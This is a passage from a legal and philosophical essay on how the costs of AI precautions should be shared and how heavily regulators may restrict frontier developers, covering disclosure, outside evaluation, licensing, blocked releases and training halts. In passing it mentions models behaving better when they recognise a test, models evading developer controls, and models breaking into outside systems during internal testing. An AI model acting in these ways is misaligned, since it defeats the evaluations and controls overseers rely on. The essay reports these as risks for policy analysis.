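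Fried also predicts that any plausible alternative will add up gains and losses across people in some way, and the cotton rules partly support her. OSHA knew that some workers would still fall ill at the limits it set, and it accepted this so that the industry could survive. Fried counts a scheme as adding up gains and losses even if it gives extra weight to fairness. So she may be right that we can't avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't follow that a developer may treat a dollar of its profit as equal to a dollar's worth of someone else's injuries.

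### What Moonshot gave up

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

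The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Moonshot's previous model, K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the new one is still far more useful to a criminal. It also seems to have kept most of its commercial value. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot remained this competitive after cutting some of its model's hacking ability, so it could probably have cut more. The feasibility standard would have required it to do so if the remaining risk was significant. The safe-level standard might have required Moonshot to keep the weights private. The cost-benefit standard is harder to apply because nobody knows how many attacks the cuts will prevent. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who finds Moonshot's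 model too weak can use that one. The cuts would prevent more attacks if DeepSeek made them too.

This precaution also burdens people outside Moonshot. A security engineer who wants to find the flaws in her company's software before criminals do now has a weaker tool. Similarly, the safeguards that several developers added in 2025 to stop novices from making biological weapons may also block a vaccine researcher's questions. Fried mentions a British railway accident after which the authorities checked all the tracks. The delays sent commuters onto the roads, where more people probably died than the checks could have saved. Safeguards could likewise do more harm than good if they leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

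A developer that keeps its weights private can reduce this cost by checking who its customers are and giving trusted ones fuller access. It should pay for the checks itself, since they let it sell a dangerous product safely. A developer that publishes its weights can't limit access this way, because anyone can run the model.

### Developers, deployers and governments

The benefit principle applies to precautions as well as compensation. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, Keating (2000) would ideally divide the burdens in proportion to the benefits. The simplest way to do this for precautions inside the model is to charge the developer and let it raise its prices. If the developer has 100 million paying customers, the $30 million precaution costs each of them 30 cents a year.

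Other precautions depend on the deployer. Suppose the business that left the model running overnight could pay people $5 million a year to watch it, and that this would also halve the chance of the accident. The business should pay, because it chose to run the model at night and keeps the resulting profits.

Once the business has hired them, the developer's $30 million precaution would prevent only $25 million of expected losses, so the cost-benefit standard would no longer require it. But a developer may skip its own precautions and rely on its customers for safety only if it has good evidence that they are actually watching. A contract term requiring them to watch isn't enough, particularly if the developer can see from its own records that the model works through the night and nobody responds to its questions.

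Stopping misuse is partly a job for governments, which already spend public money on protecting people from criminals. Only a government can arrest a hacker or share secret intelligence about a planned attack, and everyone benefits when it does. But we expect a jeweller to buy a safe even though the police patrol his street. A developer whose model makes attacks easier should likewise pay for its own safeguards, and arguably for some of the extra policing. Most of the governments that might have to deal with attacks using Moonshot's model have no easy way to collect money for policing from the company, which is based in Beijing.

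Taxpayers have a better reason to contribute when the public wants more care than the developer owes. Suppose a country adopts the cost-benefit standard, but its voters want the $40 million precaution anyway because they especially dread a chemical disaster. If the developer has full insurance at a fair premium, the precaution saves it $25 million a year, so it can contribute that much without losing anything. Taxpayers could fairly pay the other $15 million.

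### Leaving people to protect themselves

We expect people to pay for their own protection against some risks. Drivers pay for their own seat belts and airbags, for instance, although these mostly protect them from crashes that other drivers may cause. This seems fair because drivers endanger one another about equally. Keating makes the same point about no-fault car insurance, under which each driver insures against her own injuries. When the same people impose and face a risk, it makes little difference whether they pay as potential victims or potential injurers.

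Who pays makes a large difference when the people at risk are strangers to the developer. If the people near the chemical plant bought their own insurance, they would spread the cost of the accident among themselves, and the developer and its customers would pay none of it. They would also bear the full cost of buying gas alarms or moving away. Even if alarms were the cheapest way to save lives, the developer should pay for them.

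The plant's owner is in a different position, because he is a potential victim of hacking but also endangers his neighbours by storing poisonous gas. He owed them protection against hackers before frontier models existed. Suppose he used to spend $4 million a year on computer security and now needs to spend $10 million because of what the developer's model can do. He should keep paying the $4 million, and the developer should pay the additional $6 million. If this reduces the risk as much as the $30 million precaution would, the developer saves $24 million. The developer could reasonably insist on checking how he spends its money, since he would otherwise have little reason to economise.

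Often nobody can tell which model made the extra security necessary. Keating discusses background risks, which are so widespread that nobody can fairly attribute them to one activity. His example is a child who played with fire after winning a toy lighter from a gumball machine. Matches, stoves or candles could have tempted the child just as easily, so the law leaves losses like this with the people who suffer them. Routine software updates are probably a similar burden of owning a computer. But if attacks rise sharply after the release of a few powerful models, their developers could pay into a shared fund for hospitals, water companies and others that can't afford the extra security.

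Potential victims may still have to act first when nobody else can protect them in time. A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a hospital with a flaw in its software should fix the flaw immediately, even if it has a good claim that someone else should pay.

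## Setting regulatory burdens

A regulator could require every frontier developer to adopt the $30 million precaution without deciding that any of them had done wrong, just as restaurants must pass hygiene inspections even if nobody suspects a violation. General rules like these rest on public authority. Anyone who runs a dangerous activity owes other people care, but companies disagree about how much, and a government can settle the question for all of them.

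The philosopher Robert Nozick thought governments should do very little, but his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a problem that seems to need a government. Many acts may each carry too small a risk to frighten anyone but together carry a large one. Banning them all would be too strict, because people could safely do some of them, and without a government nobody is entitled to decide which. Suppose ten developers each run the example's 1-in-1,000 risk. The chance that at least one of them causes the accident is about 1 in 100 a year. A country might accept one such developer but not ten, and no developer can decide by itself how to share out the total risk.

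A rule can be general even if it applies to very few companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill under negotiation that would cover only the most advanced models, which in the United States are those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill would still set a general rule if it applied to anyone else who built such a model. An order that stops one developer from releasing one model is a special restriction, and the developer can fairly ask why the government singled it out.

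### Restricting one developer

Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, describes a gap in how the law treats dangerous people. The law punishes responsible people for their crimes and confines people whose mental illness makes them dangerous, but it can do little about a sane person preparing an attack until she commits a crime. Ferzan fills the gap with the ethics of self-defence, arguing that someone who has begun a course of criminal conduct can't complain when the state stops her, just as an attacker can't complain when her victim stops her.

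Under the strict conditions Ferzan (2014) sets out in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, the person must intend harm or be willing to risk it unjustifiably, have no excuse, and have already acted on that attitude. She can't object that she might have changed her mind, just as a gunman can't object that he might have missed. Blackman (2011), in *The Constitutionality of Social Cost*, quotes a passage in which Ferzan allows measures from electronic monitoring to unannounced searches, but only to stop that particular crime. Ferzan would also have the supervision reviewed at set times and ended once the person had dropped her plan.

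A careful developer doesn't meet these conditions. The risk it takes is permissible, and unlike the gunman, it can fairly point out that its model will probably never hurt anyone. A developer would meet them if it learned that its model could break into chemical plants, deleted the test results and released the model anyway. Ferzan's argument would then support surprise inspections until the developer had fixed the problem. The argument wouldn't cover a developer that forgot to run the test, because Ferzan doesn't count negligence as culpable.

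So restricting a careful developer needs a different justification, and Ferzan leaves room for one she calls "pure prevention". Suppose you are stuck at the bottom of a well, and your enemy pushes an innocent man down it. You can survive only by destroying the falling man with a ray gun. He has done nothing to lose his right to life, so if you may kill him, it is because nobody can fairly ask you to put his life before yours. Similarly, a government could block a careful developer's release because it can't fairly ask the people near the chemical plant to accept the danger. Blocking the release is much easier to justify than killing the man, since the developer loses only money.

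On this ground, the government needs evidence about the model, not about the developer's character. Ferzan tentatively asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state restrains a culpable person. Nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that an accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance will happen, and a company with a delayed product has less at stake than a person under house arrest. It seems enough for the government to show that the model probably has the dangerous ability and that the resulting risk is too large to accept.

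Blackman, writing about gun laws, would put the burden of persuasion on the state when it restricts someone with no record of violence, and on the individual when he has such a record. By analogy, a developer that has hidden an incident should have to show that its next model is safe. But a developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models, so even one with a clean record should have to hand over its test results. The government would then have to persuade a court that the results justify a restriction.

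### Whether to pay a developer for stopping

Suppose the developer wants to replace its harmless old model with a new one that carries the risk in the example. The new model would be worth $600 million a year more to the developer and its customers than the old one. The regulator forbids the release, although the developer has done nothing wrong and the model might never have hurt anyone.

Nozick thinks that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they restrict. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Banning him from driving puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society where almost everyone drives, and he has to pay for taxis. The people made safer by the ban should compensate him for that disadvantage.

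Nozick argues that we may have a right to stop someone from doing something risky only on condition that we compensate him. This is his reply to the objection that we either have the right, and so owe him nothing, or lack it and should leave him alone. He adds that the duty to pay discourages bans that would harm the person more than they benefit those who must compensate him.

But Nozick wouldn't compensate everybody. He thinks you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and that a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for refusing to let him use an efficient but very risky process. He first suggests that compensation is due only for banning activities that nearly everyone does. He then notices that the factory owner could describe himself as "earning a living", which nearly everyone does. So Nozick asks instead whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged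 compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other profitable ones isn't disadvantaged, though he might be if the process were his only way to earn a living.

The developer is like the manufacturer with other options. It can sell its old model while it works on making the new one safe, so it has no claim to the $600 million. It wouldn't be owed more because its founder has devoted his life to building the new model. In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield infers that Nozick's idea of disadvantage must be objective, since Nozick would give no extra compensation to a vigilante who misses the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged him.

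If governments paid developers for every blocked release, they would also create a bad incentive, since a struggling company could build a model too dangerous to release and collect the money. According to Handfield, Nozick thinks we owe nothing to someone who threatens a dangerous act only so that we will pay her not to do it, but a regulator usually couldn't tell whether a company had built its model for that reason.

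The developer has a better claim if the regulator made an unreasonable mistake, such as confusing the developer's test results with a rival's. Ferzan mentions Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg's view that pretrial detention can be compatible with the presumption of innocence if, among other things, people who are later acquitted are compensated. But a year without an accident involving the developer's model isn't comparable to an acquittal, since there would probably have been no accident even if the regulator was right about the risk. The government should compensate the developer only if the evidence it had at the time didn't support its decision.

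Without a duty to pay, though, we also lose Nozick's check on pointless bans. We need another check, such as requiring stronger evidence for heavier burdens.

### Disclosure and incident reports

The lightest regulatory burden is having to disclose the danger. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI describes a House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would impose duties like California's and New York's nationwide.

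A government can require these reports if it has good reason to think that the activity calls for care, even without evidence against a particular developer. Reports that cost the developer $1 million a year are worth having if they reduce its $100 million expected loss by more than 1%.

Requiring developers to report incidents is especially useful for near misses. Suppose an AI model gets into a chemical plant's control system, and an engineer disconnects it before any gas escapes. Nobody is hurt, so there may be nothing to sue over, and other developers might never hear about it. If the developer has to report the incident, its rivals can soon check their own models for the same weakness.

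The most common failure is box-ticking. A developer could publish a plan to "consider appropriate safeguards" and follow it perfectly without making anyone safer. It might also write down less about its tests if it expects the reports to be used in a lawsuit. A developer has less room to be vague when it is asked for specific test results, and concealing violations is riskier when employees who report them are protected. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the House draft would protect both employees and contractors who report violations.

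### Outside evaluation

A developer that tests its own model chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results. The European AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but mostly leaves this work to the developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent audits as the main feature distinguishing Illinois's law from those of California and New York.

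Under the House draft, outside organisations would audit developers twice a year, and more often if the head of the Commerce Department's AI safety unit asked. DLA Piper says the auditors would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities.

Some developers have already voluntarily given independent evaluators inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

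Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. METR's staff have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for the government, which can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic agreed to have them. If they found that a model could break into chemical plants, they could embarrass Anthropic but couldn't stop the model's release.

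Compulsory evaluation needs somewhat more evidence to justify it than disclosure does, because it costs more and exposes trade secrets. Evidence that models of this kind could plausibly cause a catastrophe should be enough. If the expected loss is $100 million a year, an evaluation costing $5 million a year is worth having if it reduces that loss by more than 5%. That seems achievable, since evaluators may notice something the developer missed.

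The greatest danger is that an evaluation reassures people without finding much. Evaluators may not know what to look for, and models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Money can also distort the result. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relying on reporting by Politico, says Anthropic has shown legislators a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. But a developer that dislikes a report could hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. It would be safer if developers paid into a common fund and the regulator chose the evaluators.

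Anthropic's draft would also give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, counted from the end of the assessment. An evaluator who found such a danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment could therefore wait seven more weeks to report it. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator finds the danger.

### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer may not act until the government approves. The government could license the developer, as it licenses pilots, after checking its security and its safety staff. It could also license every model separately, as it does new drugs, which would be a much heavier burden.

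Requiring licenses for AI models makes sense only if a single failure could be disastrous and the regulator has a test that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. Without such a test, the regulator has to guess and will tend to approve nearly everything or almost nothing. Tests for particular abilities, such as breaking into control systems, are probably good enough to justify extra checks on models that do well on them, but they can't certify that a model is safe in general.

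Delay can be expensive even when the regulator makes the right decision. If the new model turns out to be safe after a six-month review, the developer and its customers have lost $300 million of benefits. Officials may be too slow because they expect more blame for approving a disaster than for delaying a useful product.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. An application costing $50 million would take 0.25% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. Exempting small companies avoids this problem but can leave dangerous models untested. In June, Anthropic proposed compulsory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if their developers earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, as Quartz (2026) reported. A smaller company would be exempt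 even if its model could break into a chemical plant. It would be better to base the duty to test on what a model can do and help small companies pay for the tests.

### Blocking a release

On the figures above, blocking the new model costs $600 million a year and prevents an expected loss of $100 million. The block would do more good than harm only if the annual chance of the accident exceeded 6 in 1,000, or somewhat less if preventing deaths counts for more than saving money. If the $30 million precaution is available, the principle of necessity also favours letting the developer release the model with that precaution in place.

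The United States has already come close to blocking a release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law.

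Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. The company considered the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted its export controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

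The outcome looks fairly proportionate, because the restriction was short and ended once the models were safer. The procedure was much worse, because the government didn't publish the order and outsiders couldn't judge whether it had made a mistake. Ferzan discusses British control orders, under which a minister with reasonable grounds for suspicion could restrict where someone worked and whom he met. She would have an independent fact-finder examine the evidence instead, and a developer should get at least the same protection.

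Both of the main American proposals would involve judges. The Senate draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, and *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that federal courts would have a role. Stan adds that a company could challenge a decision to block its model in court, that the negotiators hadn't agreed how much power to give the government, and that nobody had published a text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

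It matters a lot whether the model may run while the court decides. Suppose the case takes six months and keeping the model off the market for that time costs $300 million. Letting it run creates an expected loss of $50 million if the annual chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, and $500 million if it is 1 in 100. If the developer wants to publish the weights, they should stay private until the case ends, because a later judgment couldn't recall them.

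Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to suspend a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster on the scale California's law calls catastrophic, with more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In June, Anthropic also listed the danger of AI speeding up AI development, but Tech Times UK reports only the other three.

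The casualty and loss thresholds measure how bad the harm would be but not how likely it is. A model that was certain to cause $900 million of damage would fall below them, while one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion might qualify, although its expected loss is only $100 million. The government might still have the power to stop the first model under another law. A better test would use both severity and probability.

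The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. In self-defence, we usually want people to wait until an attack is imminent because someone may find a gentler way to prevent it in the meantime. With open weights, waiting makes prevention harder. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that would help criminals attack chemical plants, but no criminal has made a plan yet. The first attack may be two years away, which is hardly imminent, but a court order could prevent it only if issued this week. The legal test should be whether waiting would lose the chance to prevent the harm.

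Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold, so legislators have reason to examine its draft sceptically. But it knows more about these dangers than most of them do, and they would be unwise to ignore it. They could ask independent researchers and smaller rivals to comment on the draft. The draft would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, and a weak federal replacement could leave people with less protection than they have now.

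The AI Act already lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This makes the European law much more burdensome than California's or New York's, although most developers may only ever have to deal with its paperwork.

### Halting training

Blocking a release cannot prevent accidents that happen before it. OpenAI's models were still in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Someone could also steal an unreleased model. A regulator might therefore need to stop a developer from training a model or using it even inside the company.

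A halt to development is the heaviest of the five burdens if they all last equally long, because the developer loses the knowledge it would have gained as well as the product. A two-week halt may still be lighter than a two-year ban on release. A long halt would require strong evidence, such as tests in which a partly trained model repeatedly evades its developer's controls and no one knows how to prevent it. A high score on a hacking test wouldn't be enough if the developer could keep the model securely isolated.

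A mistaken halt can also set back safety research, since people learn how to control models partly by studying them. If only one developer has to stop, a less careful rival may overtake it. Regulators should therefore halt all frontier developers, preferably in several countries, when a danger is common to all frontier models. If the danger comes from one developer's poor security, they need to stop only that developer.

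California's and New York's laws give officials no express power to halt training. Anthropic's draft would let a court suspend a model's "release or use" and would prevent other federal departments from suspending its development. If "use" doesn't include training, the federal government would have no way under the draft to stop a dangerous training run.

### Regulation and lawsuits

Shavell compares regulation with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more than regulators, which favours liability. A regulator might order a $30 million precaution without realising that a $10 million one would work as well, whereas a developer that must pay for accidents has a reason to find the cheaper one. Lawsuits also cost nothing in years without an accident.

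The other two considerations favour regulating catastrophic risks. The developer can't pay more than $40 billion of a $100 billion loss, and victims may be unable to prove whose model hurt them. Liability alone may be enough for a model that occasionally wrecks a customer's files, but it is a poor way to control a danger that could bankrupt the developer and kill potential claimants.

Nozick gives a further argument for acting in advance. If we permit a harmful act only when the victim is fully compensated, and full compensation is impossible, we in effect forbid the act. This can't apply to every small risk of death, or we would have to ban trains and mines, which he recognises are valuable enough to allow. But it explains why the developer can't buy the right to endanger people's lives just by promising to pay their families; someone has to decide beforehand that the risk is acceptable.

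He also thinks people stay afraid even when they are promised compensation. If someone might break your arm next month and promises you $2,000 if he does, the fear will probably make your month worse. Most people wouldn't feel the same about a tiny chance of a gas leak, so fear is a weaker reason to regulate AI than the fact that money can't compensate the dead.

The best argument for liability is that fixed rules go out of date. A law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations doesn't cover a dangerous model that someone learns to train with a tenth as many. A developer that only has to test for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control has no legal reason to look for other dangers. If it has to pay for whatever harm its model does, it has a reason to look for dangers legislators haven't thought of.

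Courts adapt slowly, however. They may not decide until 2030 whether a developer took enough care with a model it released in 2026, when the answer may be of little use to anyone building a new one. A regulator can respond sooner if the law gives it a broad standard to apply. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could then ask about chemical plants this year and something else next year. But developers wouldn't know exactly what the secretary would accept, so officials should publish their expectations and update them often. The House draft takes a cruder approach, with reporting and audit duties that would expire after three years. That would force Congress to reconsider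 them, but it might leave the country without any rules if Congress couldn't agree on new ones.

A government can use regulation and liability together, as it does for cars. The developer should then still have to pay for the gas leak, even if it had passed every required test. Passing them is good evidence that it was allowed to run the model, but the hiker was allowed to break into the cabin and still owed for the window. The regulator's approval also didn't make the risk less one-sided or give the families a share of the profits. If passing the tests ended the developer's duty to pay, the developer would lose its reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed.
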